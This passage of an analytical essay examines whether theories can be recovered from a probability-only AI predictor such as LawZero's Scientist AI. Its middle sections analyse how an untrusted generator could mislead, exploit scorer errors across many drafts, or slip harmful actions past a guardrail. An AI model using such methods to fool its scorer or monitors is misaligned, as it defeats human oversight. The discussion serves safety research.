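The user can require plain names for a program's variables, but can't check whether the names are right by testing the program's predictions. Suppose a program contains a hidden variable called "stress hormone" whose values follow kidney function. Renaming it would leave every prediction the same, but the wrong name might lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug. The user can avoid this problem for quantities that people can measure by defining each variable by its measurement procedure. For hidden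 variables, the best check may be to ask the predictor how likely the name is to be correct.

Formal theories can also be too long to understand. A neural network is a program, so if the language had no length limit, the AI could output its own network as a theory. Huang and colleagues rejected any formula that relied on a lookup table or too many fitted constants. Most models rarely broke this rule, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did so on 9.3% of problems. Shorter programs can also be hard to understand, just as mathematicians may need a long time to understand a proof that a computer has already verified.

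A strict length limit makes theories readable but less accurate. If a disease depends on thousands of small influences, no one-page program will predict it well. A doctor could ask for the best theory that fits on one page and compare it with the predictor. If the theory predicts 80% of cases correctly and the predictor 92%, the doctor knows how much accuracy the short theory loses, but not which influences it leaves out.

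The most serious drawback is that a fixed vocabulary excludes new concepts. *LLM-AutoSciLab* points out that NewtonBench gives agents the relevant variables for each law in advance, so its scores are little evidence of how well agents would do if they had to work out what to measure. Deleu and colleagues likewise left graphs with hidden variables to future work.

Letting the AI define new terms from old ones only partly solves this. Density, for example, is mass divided by volume, so any theory that uses the word can be restated without it. The definition makes the theory shorter and easier to read, but it doesn't let the language express anything new. Many important scientific concepts were not abbreviations of this kind.

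In the 1920s, physicists knew of two particles inside atoms, protons and electrons. They explained the nitrogen nucleus as 14 protons and 7 electrons, which gave the correct mass and electric charge. An AI limited to those two words could have output the same theory, and it would have passed any test that used only mass and charge. But the theory predicted the wrong value for a third property, called spin. A nucleus made of these 21 particles should have had a spin equal to half of an odd number, while experiments showed a whole number. The explanation was a new particle, the neutron, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932. The nitrogen nucleus contains 7 protons and 7 neutrons, and an even number of these particles gives a whole-number spin.

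A predictor could have warned the physicists by giving a high probability to the statement that no theory with only protons and electrons fits all the data. A more flexible hypothesis language could have done better by letting the AI add an unnamed particle and list its mass, charge and spin. People could have tested that theory and named the particle themselves. But this freedom would also let the AI fit almost any data by inventing enough particles, and it would again give the AI a choice of which ones to invent. A length penalty discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

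## The view that an untrusted writer can be paired with a trusted scorer

A physicist in the 1920s could have proposed the neutron in ordinary language by writing that the nucleus contains an uncharged particle about as heavy as a proton, and any colleague would have understood. LawZero's current design still allows theories to be proposed this way, because a generator writes hypotheses and arguments in plain sentences. The predictor then gives each sentence a probability.

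Fornasiere and colleagues expect the generator to produce some misleading or self-serving arguments. They argue that this doesn't matter as long as a neutral predictor evaluates the arguments and the generator can't act without the predictor's approval. Scientists would then get readable explanations, along with probabilities they can use to judge how far to rely on each one. How well this works depends on which faults scientists can detect from a probability.

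### From trusted theories to trusted answers

Bengio originally treated the writer as the trusted part. In *AI Scientists*, a 2023 blog post, he proposed two neural networks. The first, the "AI Scientist", would generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability, perhaps in pieces comparable to scientific papers. The second would learn from the first how to answer questions. Bengio called it the "AI Agent" because someone could ask it how to achieve a goal and then act on the answer. He considered the AI Scientist the safest kind of AI because it has no goals and does not plan.

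By 2025, the name "Scientist AI" covered both a "world model" that would generate causal theories and an "inference machine" that would average over those theories to answer questions. The theories would also provide artificial training examples for the inference machine, much as a program that knows only the rules of Go can generate unlimited practice games.

The 2026 design instead places trust in the predictor, the question-answering network that Bengio once called the AI Agent, and requires its answers to be honest. A generator called the Explainer only suggests latent statements for the predictor to score. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth.

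The change probably reflects how hard it is to check a writer. The 2025 world model had a well-defined target, the posterior over theories, but the space of theories is so large that no one can be sure a network has found every plausible one. The Explainer only has to propose statements relevant to a query. It is easier to build, but a theory's chance of appearing in its output no longer has to match the theory's probability.

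### How an explanation produces a number

The predictor can answer a query immediately, or the Explainer can first propose a small set of latent statements. In the second case, the system draws a truth value for each statement using the predictor's probabilities. The predictor then answers the query on the assumption that those values are correct. The system repeats this K times and takes the average:

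P(y given x) ≈ [P(y given x and z₁) + P(y given x and z₂) + ... + P(y given x and z_K)] / K

Here z₁ is the set of truth values in the first draw, z₂ the set in the second, and so on. In the disease example, the latent statement might be "the protein drives the inflammation", with probability 0.75. If it is true in 78 of 100 draws, the answer is 0.78 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.1, or about 0.72. With more draws, the answer approaches 0.70.

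The system can return the latent statements along with the number, as an explanation trace. A doctor would then see that the 0.70 depends on an unresolved question about the direction of one arrow.

If the predictor were perfect, the choice of latent statements would not affect the result. Averaging over "the patient has blue eyes" would also give 0.70, because the drug's chance of working is the same whatever the patient's eye colour. The choice matters only because real predictors make errors, and a good choice reduces them. Bengio and colleagues use a proof sketch as an example. Suppose the predictor at first gives a conjecture a probability of 0.60. The Explainer then supplies a ten-step proof, and the predictor gives each step a probability of 0.99 if the earlier steps are correct. The whole proof is correct with probability 0.90, so the conjecture must be at least that probable.

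A generator could also choose statements that make the errors worse. In Potash's tests, even the best language models showed small gaps between their direct answers and their weighted averages. A generator with many statements to choose from could pick the ones with the largest gaps to push the answer up or down.

The eye-colour example also shows that a trace can be accurate yet explain nothing. Fornasiere and colleagues hope that predictions will have to pass through a causal model that people can inspect, which would make any hidden goals easier to detect. But if the statements in the trace are irrelevant, the network computes the answer internally, where nobody can see how. A user can test for this by checking how much each statement changes the answer. The statement about the protein changes it from 0.1 to 0.9, while the one about eye colour leaves it at 0.70.

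### The claim behind the claim

Bengio and colleagues set a rule for training data that record only what somebody said. Whenever someone claims x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among the latent statements that might explain why they said it. It can add others, such as statements about the speaker's motives.

Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.30 that a company's new drug works, and the company then reports that it does. The company would publish such a report with probability 0.95 if the drug worked and 0.60 if it didn't, so the report raises the probability only to 0.40. An independent laboratory might report success with probability 0.80 if the drug worked and 0.05 if it didn't. Its report would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.87.

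Without this rule, the generator could explain every report by its source's habits, and the predictor might learn only who tends to say what. The rule makes the predictor estimate whether the claim itself is true, even in fields like history and psychology, where the training data contain few established facts. This matters for communicating theories because a published theory is also somebody's claim.

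The rule ensures that the statement is present, but not that the network interprets it as people do. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will, because the same words have to explain so many different records. They say any working system should be tested on this, for example by checking whether it assigns the same probability to paraphrases and translations of a statement.

### Scoring an argument step by step

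Suppose the generator argues that a new steel won't rust at sea:

1. The steel contains enough chromium to react with oxygen in the air.
2. The reaction forms a thin layer of oxide.
3. The layer covers the whole surface.
4. Salt water does not break the layer down.
5. The layer keeps water and oxygen away from the iron underneath.

The predictor gives each of the five steps a probability of 0.95 if the earlier steps are true. The probability that the whole argument is right is therefore 0.95^5, or about 0.77. A reader who checked the steps one at a time might find each convincing and be far too confident in the conclusion.

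The steel might resist rust for some other reason even if the argument is wrong. If the chance of that is 0.40, the probability of the conclusion is 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.40, or about 0.86. The predictor's direct estimate for the conclusion should be close to this figure, and a large difference would suggest an error.

The scores for individual steps can be more useful than the total. If the fourth step had a probability of 0.81 and the other four had 0.99, the total would be almost the same, at 0.78, but the manufacturer would know to test the oxide layer in salt water first.

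A high total is a poor goal for the generator, because adding a step can never raise it. The statement "something in the steel affects how fast it rusts" would score almost 1 and give the manufacturer no information. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, latent statements have to help explain the training data, which discourages empty statements. A user could set a similar requirement, for instance that the predictor must give the conclusion a much higher probability when the steps are assumed to be true.

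### Support from proofs and debates

Computer scientists have long studied how to check work from an untrusted source. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 has smaller factors by multiplying 83 by 97, no matter who suggested those numbers. Fornasiere and colleagues cite stronger results from the 1990s, which show that any formal proof can be rewritten so that a checker who reads only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits will catch a false proof at least half the time. Ten independent checks would miss a false proof less than once in a thousand attempts.

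Arguments about diseases or steel can't be checked this way, because their steps are only probable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a closer match. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and a second AI, the estimator, gives each one a probability. They then repeat this with a smaller claim whose probability the prover disputes, until they reach a question that a person can judge.

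This design addresses a weakness of earlier debates, in which a dishonest debater could split a false claim into so many parts that an honest opponent couldn't find the flaw. The estimator doesn't have to find it, because small doubts about many parts add up. If 100 independent parts each have a probability of 0.99, the chance that all of them are true is only 0.37. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one.

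The theorem assumes that people judge the final questions correctly and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in assessing its parts do not change the overall verdict. Long chains of steps are often unstable. If the probability of every step in the steel argument is off by 0.02 in the same direction, the total could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.86. A 100-step argument has a total probability of 0.90 if each step has a probability of 0.999, but 0.37 if each has 0.99, so an error of less than one percentage point per step can reverse the verdict. Arguments with several independent lines of support are usually more stable.

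LawZero's design also has no opponent to dispute the predictor's scores and no human judge to make the final decision, so the case for trusting the scores rests on how the predictor was trained. The theorem therefore gives some support to dividing the work between a writer and a scorer, but it doesn't guarantee that LawZero's way of dividing it is safe.

### Theories tested against later papers

There is some evidence that theories written in ordinary language can be scored by their predictions. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Theorizer that writes theories about artificial intelligence and language processing. Given a topic, it finds up to 100 relevant papers, extracts their results and proposes laws, each with the conditions under which it should hold and the evidence for it.

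The team generated theories on 100 topics with GPT-4.1. Some runs used the papers, and others used only what the model had learned in training. In each case, the instructions emphasised either accuracy or novelty. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then derived about five predictions from each law and checked them against papers published in the six months after the system's information ended. To count as a test, a paper had to report a specific comparison, such as translation quality with and without a certain method. The team evaluated 2,983 laws using 4,554 papers.

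| Aim and source of the laws | Support for tested predictions | Laws with at least one test | Generator's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, from memory | 88% | 45% | 79% |
| Accuracy, with papers | 90% | 51% | 83% |
| Novelty, from memory | 34% | 4% | 67% |
| Novelty, with papers | 61% | 16% | 76% |

The accuracy results are encouraging but probably too favourable, because researchers publish successes more often than failures. A language model also made all the judgements about what the papers showed. A law can also predict correctly while being wrong about the mechanism, as the searches for equations showed.

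The generator was much too confident about its novel laws, which is an argument for having a separate scorer. However, its estimates aren't exactly comparable with the support figures, because the estimates cover all the laws and the support figures cover only those that later papers tested. Those papers tested only 34 of the 799 novel laws written from memory, so a scientist who wanted new theories would usually have to rely on a score that nobody had yet checked.

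A scorer also can't help with theories that the generator never writes. When Jansen and colleagues repeatedly asked for theories on the same topic, the ones written from memory soon became mostly duplicates. Access to papers produced more variety.

### What a truth score misses

The main objection to this design is that a text can mislead people even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a summary correctly says that a drug reduces inflammation in 70% of patients, usually within a month, and costs less than its rivals, but leaves out that the drug is dangerous for people with failing kidneys. The predictor would give every sentence a high probability. A summary would score just as well if it stated the danger in the first line or mentioned it only in the last paragraph.

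Choosing what to include gives the generator the freedom that the probability-only interface was meant to remove. If 1,000 true statements are relevant to the drug and an explanation has room for five, there are about 8 trillion selections. The generator therefore has about 43 bits of free choice before it decides on the order or wording.

Bengio and colleagues address a related worry by arguing that an explanation that doesn't really support its conclusion will lead to inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises. This should help with bad arguments for false conclusions, but not with selective summaries, because their statements are true and consistent.

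Choosing the best of many drafts raises the chance that the predictor approves a bad argument. Suppose a claim is false, and the predictor mistakenly approves one in 200 of the bad arguments for it. If the generator writes 1,000 drafts and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is 99%. A low direct estimate for the claim could still alert the user, but people need arguments most when the direct estimate is unreliable.

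A generator that learns from the predictor's scores could find such errors faster than by chance. Bengio discussed with 80,000 Hours the similar problem of a separately trained agent learning to get harmful actions past a guardrail. He called the fully adversarial case "hopeless", because no guardrail will ever be perfect. His solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together as a single network, which would also estimate how reliable its answers are. Training could then avoid pushing the agent into areas where the guardrail is uncertain, and the system could reject queries it can't answer reliably.

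That would help, but only with errors that the network flags as doubtful. Suppose it flags four out of five of the bad arguments that would otherwise be approved. With 1,000 drafts, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 99% to 63%, but with 5,000 it is back to 99%. Limiting the number of drafts is simpler and may be more effective, since with ten drafts the chance would be 1%. But a generator with so few attempts is also less likely to find a good new theory.

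### Scoring the effects of a text

The best reply to the objection is that the predictor can also estimate how a text will affect its readers. The guardrail could apply its usual log-odds comparison to releasing the text versus releasing nothing, although Bengio and colleagues define that comparison only for numerical answers.

Suppose the harm is that a certain clinic gives the drug to a patient with failing kidneys in the next year. If the system releases nothing, the chance of this is 0.5%. Every sentence in the selective summary is true, but it omits the risk to the kidneys, and releasing it would raise the chance to 2%, an increase of 1.4 in the log-odds. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block it. A summary that warned about the kidneys might lower the chance to 0.2%, and the guardrail would release it.

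The pairing works here because somebody specified the harm in advance. A text that makes researchers favour theory A over an equally probable theory B may waste years of work without causing any of the specified harms. To catch this, the predictor could estimate what people would believe after reading the text. If the risk to kidney patients is 5%, and the predictor predicts that a typical reader of the summary would put it below 1%, the summary is misleading whether or not anyone gets hurt. But somebody still has to decide which beliefs to check.

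Users might not be able to run this check themselves. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version of the system should refuse questions about how agents behave, to prevent people from asking, for example, what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. The ban may also cover questions about how readers would react, in which case the operator would have to run the check.

Small effects can also add up. Suppose the chance of some harm is 0.1%, and each text the system releases raises the log-odds by 0.1, far below the threshold. If the effects add, 50 such texts would raise the chance to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem for numerical answers and suggest dividing a total risk budget among releases, but leave the details to future work.

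The same predictor would score both truth and effects, so a draft that exploits an error in one score may also benefit from an error in the other. Even if both scores were perfect, many texts would pass. If one in 1,000 of the possible five-statement selections passed, the generator would still have about 33 of its 43 bits of free choice.

A program could take over much of that choice. It could collect 1,000 candidate statements from several generators, use the predictor to measure how much the answer depends on each, and show the user the five that matter most. The generators would affect the result only through the candidates they supply, and one generator could supply a statement that another left out. The user would get a list of important statements instead of a connected argument, and would have to work out how the statements fit together. The ranking rule would need care, because a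 statement about a danger that affects one patient in a hundred barely changes the average answer and could easily miss the top five.

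## Whether an accurate predictor contains a theory to recover

A user can read out a theory through queries, whether arrow by arrow or bit by bit, only if the predictor's answers are consistent with a single theory. They might not be, because a network could predict the path of a planet or the course of a disease with thousands of rules of thumb, each accurate for some cases. A user who asked such a network about the underlying law might get a different law from each batch of queries.

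A predictor that fully met its training objective would match the Bayesian posterior on every query, including those about forces and hidden causes. It would then answer exactly as a weighted set of theories would, whatever its network looked like inside. Real networks only approximate the posterior, so whether they answer this way has to be tested in practice. Consistency tests like those by Potash can't settle it, because answers can obey the laws of probability and still follow a nonsensical law of physics.

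### Accurate orbits and the wrong law

The best-known evidence against a hidden theory comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network learned to predict the next position from the positions of a star and up to ten planets, recorded at intervals of a week or six months. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems it had not seen.

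The team wanted to know whether the network had learned the law that produces orbits, F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², as well as the orbits themselves. They fine-tuned it (trained it a little further on a new task) to output the strength of the force on a planet. The new data covered 9,000 systems, plus two force values from each of 1,000 test systems, so that within a test system only the distance still varied. The team then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted 1,000 of the network's answers, and ran this search on five different samples.

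The five searches gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). Three did not contain the distance. As a check, the team gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

This check had an advantage over the network. A light planet's orbit reveals the star's mass but almost nothing about the planet's own, so the network had to infer the planet's mass from the two force values. But the team also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion should reveal both masses. The search then gave F ∝ m₁ / eʳ, a force that correctly weakens with distance but doesn't depend on the second mass.

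The team found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal next move. When the team fine-tuned these networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often misplaced pieces, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The networks had learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict moves. A medical predictor trained only on outcomes might likewise fail to distinguish two diseases that usually end the same way.

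Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the force at the other times were poor. Any of these models could have recited Newton's law, so a system's predictions may not follow the law it gives when asked.

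### Looking for the law inside the network

Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the network's failure to the way its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random initial code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and a network that cannot measure distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

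Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves and varied how many past positions each network could use. They then examined the networks with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activity, fitted to match a known quantity. They scored each match by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit.

| Past positions available | Fit to the ellipse's shape | Fit to the force |
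|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, much as Kepler did before Newton. With only two positions, it computed the force. The reason is that, over a short time step t, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × t²

A network given only two positions has to calculate the acceleration, which depends on the force. This restriction therefore supplies part of Newton's theory in advance. Every star in these simulations also had the same mass, so the experiment couldn't show whether the network had learned how mass affects the force.

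The ellipse network made the better predictions, because a long history helps to average out noise. This counts against the hope that accuracy will lead to deeper theories. A user could recover Kepler's ellipses from such a network, which are a theory of a kind. But they would fail for a planet that orbits between two stars, where Newton's law still works.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. The team repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe to the network before fine-tuning. The probe's readings correlated with the inverse-square pattern at above 0.90, even under conditions outside the training range. With methods that adapt the network, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. During fine-tuning, the network discarded quantities that change along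 an orbit, such as distance and speed, and relied on constants such as mass. That would explain why three of the five formulas left out the distance.

However, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) describes networks trained on video of a swinging pendulum. Their internal activity contained a quantity much like energy. But readings from networks with random, untrained weights also correlated strongly with energy, so a high correlation alone is weak evidence that a network uses it. In the trained networks, the quantity should have stayed constant but drifted when they predicted many steps ahead. Correcting the drift improved 50-step predictions in every network trained on a pendulum that conserves energy.

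Later work has improved on the original result but has not solved the problem. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) reuses the force test with a different training objective and positions measured relative to the star. Agreement with the true direction of the force rose from 0.337 to 0.544, where 1 is perfect. A score of 0.544 is equivalent to an arrow pointing about 57 degrees off the direction to the star.

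The orbit networks probably contained more of Newton's law than the first test suggested, but this is little help to someone who can only query them. Both replies relied on access to the network's internals and on knowing which quantity to look for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their network never outputs Newton's equations, and that a system for discovering new laws would need another component to find the laws and write them down.

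### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that someone who can only question a sufficiently capable agent can still learn how its environment works from the agent's choices. The result applies to environments with a finite number of states, at least two possible actions, and rules that can involve chance but cannot change over time. The agent must be able to see the current state, and some sequence of actions must lead from any state to any other.

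The agent accepts any goal of up to n sequential steps and does not choose at random. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

The procedure offers the agent a choice of goals. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent can aim for the door to open at most k times in 100 pulls, or for it to open more than k times, and its first move shows which goal it has chosen. The chance of at most 29 openings is 0.46, and the chance of at most 30 is 0.55. A perfect agent therefore switches goals between k = 29 and k = 30, which shows that the lever opens the door about 30% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action gives a table of transition probabilities, which are the chances of each next state.

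If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.07. Lowering that bound to 0.01 would require goals of almost 4,700 steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results can make choices that contain no information about these probabilities.

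They tested the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on increasing amounts of experience. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. Even so, the average error in the recovered table was low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A predictor doesn't pursue goals, so a user can't offer it this choice, but they can ask it how likely the door is to open if somebody pulls the lever. Richens and colleagues describe passive oracles as "essentially world models". The result therefore carries over to an accurate predictor almost trivially, but it guarantees only a table of what happens next.

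The orbit network already had something close to such a table, since it predicted the next position almost perfectly. So the two papers do not contradict each other. A system can contain an excellent world model, as Richens and colleagues use the term, without containing anything like Newton's law. They also point out that if two quantities change in the same time step, the table generally can't show which one affects the other. For example, it might not show whether a protein drives inflammation or the reverse.

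Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, if they fail less than half the time, and to environments they can only partly observe. But the goals must refer to the environment's hidden states. If they refer only to what the agent observes, an agent can succeed perfectly without knowing anything about those states. The same may be true of predictors, which is a good reason to train them on questions about hidden causes as well as outcomes.

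A related theorem shows that causal models can be recovered from agents that cope well when their environment changes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the recovery procedure assumes unlimited, exact queries, and lists recovering world models from behaviour as an open problem. It also asks whose variables the recovered model would use. A correct model might still be hard to learn from if no scientist recognises its variables.

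### Why latent statements might help

The orbit network only had to predict positions. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would also have to assign probabilities to latent statements, such as "this star is heavier than the Sun". These statements would be included only if they helped to predict the data.

Bengio and colleagues expect explanations based on facts about the world to be favoured, because one fact can explain many records. Suppose 50 laboratories report that a compound melts at 80°C, and there are 128 possible values. Encoding the reports separately takes 7 bits each, or 350 in total. Encoding the melting point once takes 7 bits, and if each laboratory has a 0.9 chance of reporting it correctly, the 50 matching reports add only about 8 more. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore strongly favours the explanation with a real melting point.

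The same argument favours one law of gravity over a separate law for each group of stars. The design also requires every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event. This should make a network less likely to use a new law for each new case.

Compression favours Newton over Kepler only if the data are varied enough. If the data contain only simple orbits, a statement about an ellipse can improve predictions as much as a statement about a force. Data on tides, falling objects and spacecraft paths would favour Newton, because one law of force explains them all and ellipses don't. A predictor trained on a large body of science would have data this varied for gravity, but it may not for a rare disease. If the data cover only a few hundred patients with similar records, a shallow pattern could predict them as well as the real mechanism does.

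Bengio and colleagues assume, but do not claim to have proved, that factual statements will be favored over the alternatives. They say this assumption should be tested in any real system, partly by inspecting the latent statements that the generator proposes.

### Beliefs that no statement expresses

Even a predictor with an excellent theory might not be able to express all of it. Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the general problem of getting a model to report what it has learned when its outputs need not reflect its internal beliefs. Bengio and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their predictor uses the same language for observed and hidden facts, so it should be able to interpret new statements about hidden facts from the meanings of familiar words.

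They concede that this may not reach non-verbal beliefs, or deductions that stay in the network's internal layers, but argue that their safety case does not depend on fully solving the problem.

The harm to science is more direct, because the information hidden in the network may be the discovery. Suppose the network combines the activity of 300 genes into one internal signal that predicts scarring. Queries can include mathematics and code, so somebody could in principle write the signal as a formula and ask about it. But the design limits the length of queries, and a doctor would have no reason to think of that formula.

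A user could compare the predictor's forecasts from a patient's full record with its forecasts from latent statements alone, just as a doctor can measure how much accuracy a one-page theory loses. A large gap could indicate a new concept, or just many small details that nobody has put into words.

### An experiment that could settle it

None of these experiments used a predictor trained to give probabilities for latent statements. A direct test would be to train one on a simulated world, recover the world's law through queries alone, and check whether the recovered law holds outside the training range. The simulated world should follow an altered law, as in NewtonBench, such as gravity that weakens with distance to the power of 1.5. Bengio and colleagues suggest that experiments could start by fine-tuning an existing language model with their method, which would greatly reduce the compute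 needed for an early version.

The training data could include motions at distances from 1 to 10 units and reports from simulated observers, but no forces and no statement of the law. The testers would then ask the network how likely it is that the force at 10 units is less than half the force at 5, less than a third, and so on. The right ratio is 0.354, while Newton's law would give 0.25. They would repeat this for other distances, masses and stars. If the network had only a patchwork of rules, as the orbit network seemed to, the ratio implied by its answers would probably change from one group of stars to another.

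Next, the testers would write down the law and try it at 30 units, because a wrong law can look almost right inside the training range. An exponential law that matched the true force at 5 and 10 units would be only 9% too strong at 7.5 units but about 12 times too weak at 30. The testers could also check whether the formula has the right form up to algebraic equivalence, as Huang and colleagues do for their simulated laws.

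If the recovered law works at 30 units, the predictor contained a theory that queries could recover. If the law fails there but the predictor still forecasts the motion correctly, the network has probably learned something that the queries did not recover. If the predictor fails there too, it may only have fitted a curve to the training data. Running the same test on a predictor trained without latent statements would show whether those statements were responsible for the result.

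Success would still depend on testers already knowing to ask about forces. A harder version could add a planet that pulls on the others but appears in none of the records. A second team, not told about the planet, would have to find it from the predictor's answers.

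## What people learn from answers without reasons

Even if a predictor contains a theory that queries could recover, people still have to learn it from the answers. Nobody has tested this with a system like Scientist AI, but for about a decade people have been learning from superhuman programs that give no reasons. The closest case is Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. For any position, a modern Go program shows the best moves, the estimated chance of winning after each one and the moves likely to follow, but it doesn't explain why a move is good.

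### Go players and winning probabilities

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined whether professionals played better afterwards. Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to compare more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 with the moves the program would have played. If the program's move would give a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the player's move is three percentage points worse. The comparison took 58 billion simulated game patterns.

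Shin and colleagues found that professionals made significantly better decisions once superhuman programs existed. They also found that players more often made moves nobody had played before in the recorded games, and that these moves became associated with better decisions.

Part of this improvement may be memorisation. A program judged the moves, so a player who copied a program's moves would score well without understanding them. The gains were largest early in the game, which is the easiest part to memorise because every game starts from an empty board. The study also compares different periods, and other things changed in those years. Shin and colleagues write only that AI "may have improved" human decisions.

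*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, by Shin, Kim and Kim, uses 1.3 million Go moves to compare learning from an AI's moves with learning from its evaluations of possible moves. After AlphaGo's victory, players could study the moves in its published games, but they couldn't use it to analyze other positions. From October 2017, the open-source program Leela Zero let them enter any position and see how it evaluated the alternatives. Players' decisions became more like an AI's after they could see these evaluations, but not when they could see only an AI's moves.

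The essayist Henrik Karlsson points out that Leela Zero let players see its reasoning, through tools such as Lizzie, and also gave them direct access, so they could study far more positions than before. Their improvement may therefore have come from the extra practice.

Either explanation is encouraging for a probability-only interface. The program's reasoning, as researchers call it, is a set of moves and numbers, all of which a predictor could provide. A user could ask for the chance of winning after each of the 361 possible first moves and take the highest. Repeating this for 20 consecutive moves would need at most 7,030 queries, or about seven seconds at 1,000 queries a second. The result still contains much more information than one probability, since a whole-percent figure for every point on the board can carry about 2,400 bits.

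Go players have to put the reasons into words themselves. Nordic Go Dojo's *How should we learn from the AI?* explains that strong players think of stones as weak or strong, important or unimportant, and plan accordingly. They divide the board into parts and weigh the parts against each other, while a program evaluates the whole board at once. If a move lowers the chance of winning from 60% to 45%, a player might suspect that a group of stones in the corner has become weak. To test this, the player can add a stone that makes the corner safe and have the program evaluate the move again. If the move no longer lowers the chance of winning, the weak corner was probably the reason.

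This works because players have both a vocabulary and a short list of things to try, which the engineers with Deutsch's oracle lacked. But it doesn't always happen. Lee Sedol described copying an AI's moves as copying "from an answer key" in a magazine article, which the forum user towforce quoted in a reply to smatovic's *Article* (2026). Players who do this may win more games without being able to tell a student why.

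### Chess ideas taught without words

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people chess ideas that only a machine had learned. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game entirely by playing against itself. They searched its network for patterns of activity that accompanied particular plans, preferring patterns that involved few parts of the network. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI could learn it from examples.

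Each remaining pattern became a set of chess puzzles. Four grandmasters, all among the strongest players in the world, first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these patterns. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred sequence of moves, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

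| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before seeing AlphaZero's moves and 24 afterward. All four improved, one of them by only one puzzle. Nobody took the same tests without seeing the moves, so some of the gain could be due to practice or to easier puzzles in the second test. But the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

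The grandmasters' comments show that they could often supply the missing reason. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to tempt the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back. After seeing the moves, the grandmaster explained that the pawn's advance weakened Black's plans and gave White a target to attack. The same player had solved none of the four puzzles for this idea before the training and two of the four new ones afterwards.

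The grandmaster did not learn another idea, which was to give up material in exchange for space and active pieces. In the final test, he or she rejected AlphaZero's move because a rook could then defend Black's extra material. In AlphaZero's calculations, the rook was badly placed on that square. The grandmaster had seen the right moves in similar positions, but the moves alone did not show how much weight to give each consideration.

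Schut and colleagues couldn't fully name the ideas either, so they described them by their connections to familiar ones, such as control of space. They also needed access to AlphaZero's internals to choose the puzzles. A user who saw only probabilities could recover AlphaZero's moves, but would have to find the instructive positions some other way.

### A formula that needed an explanation

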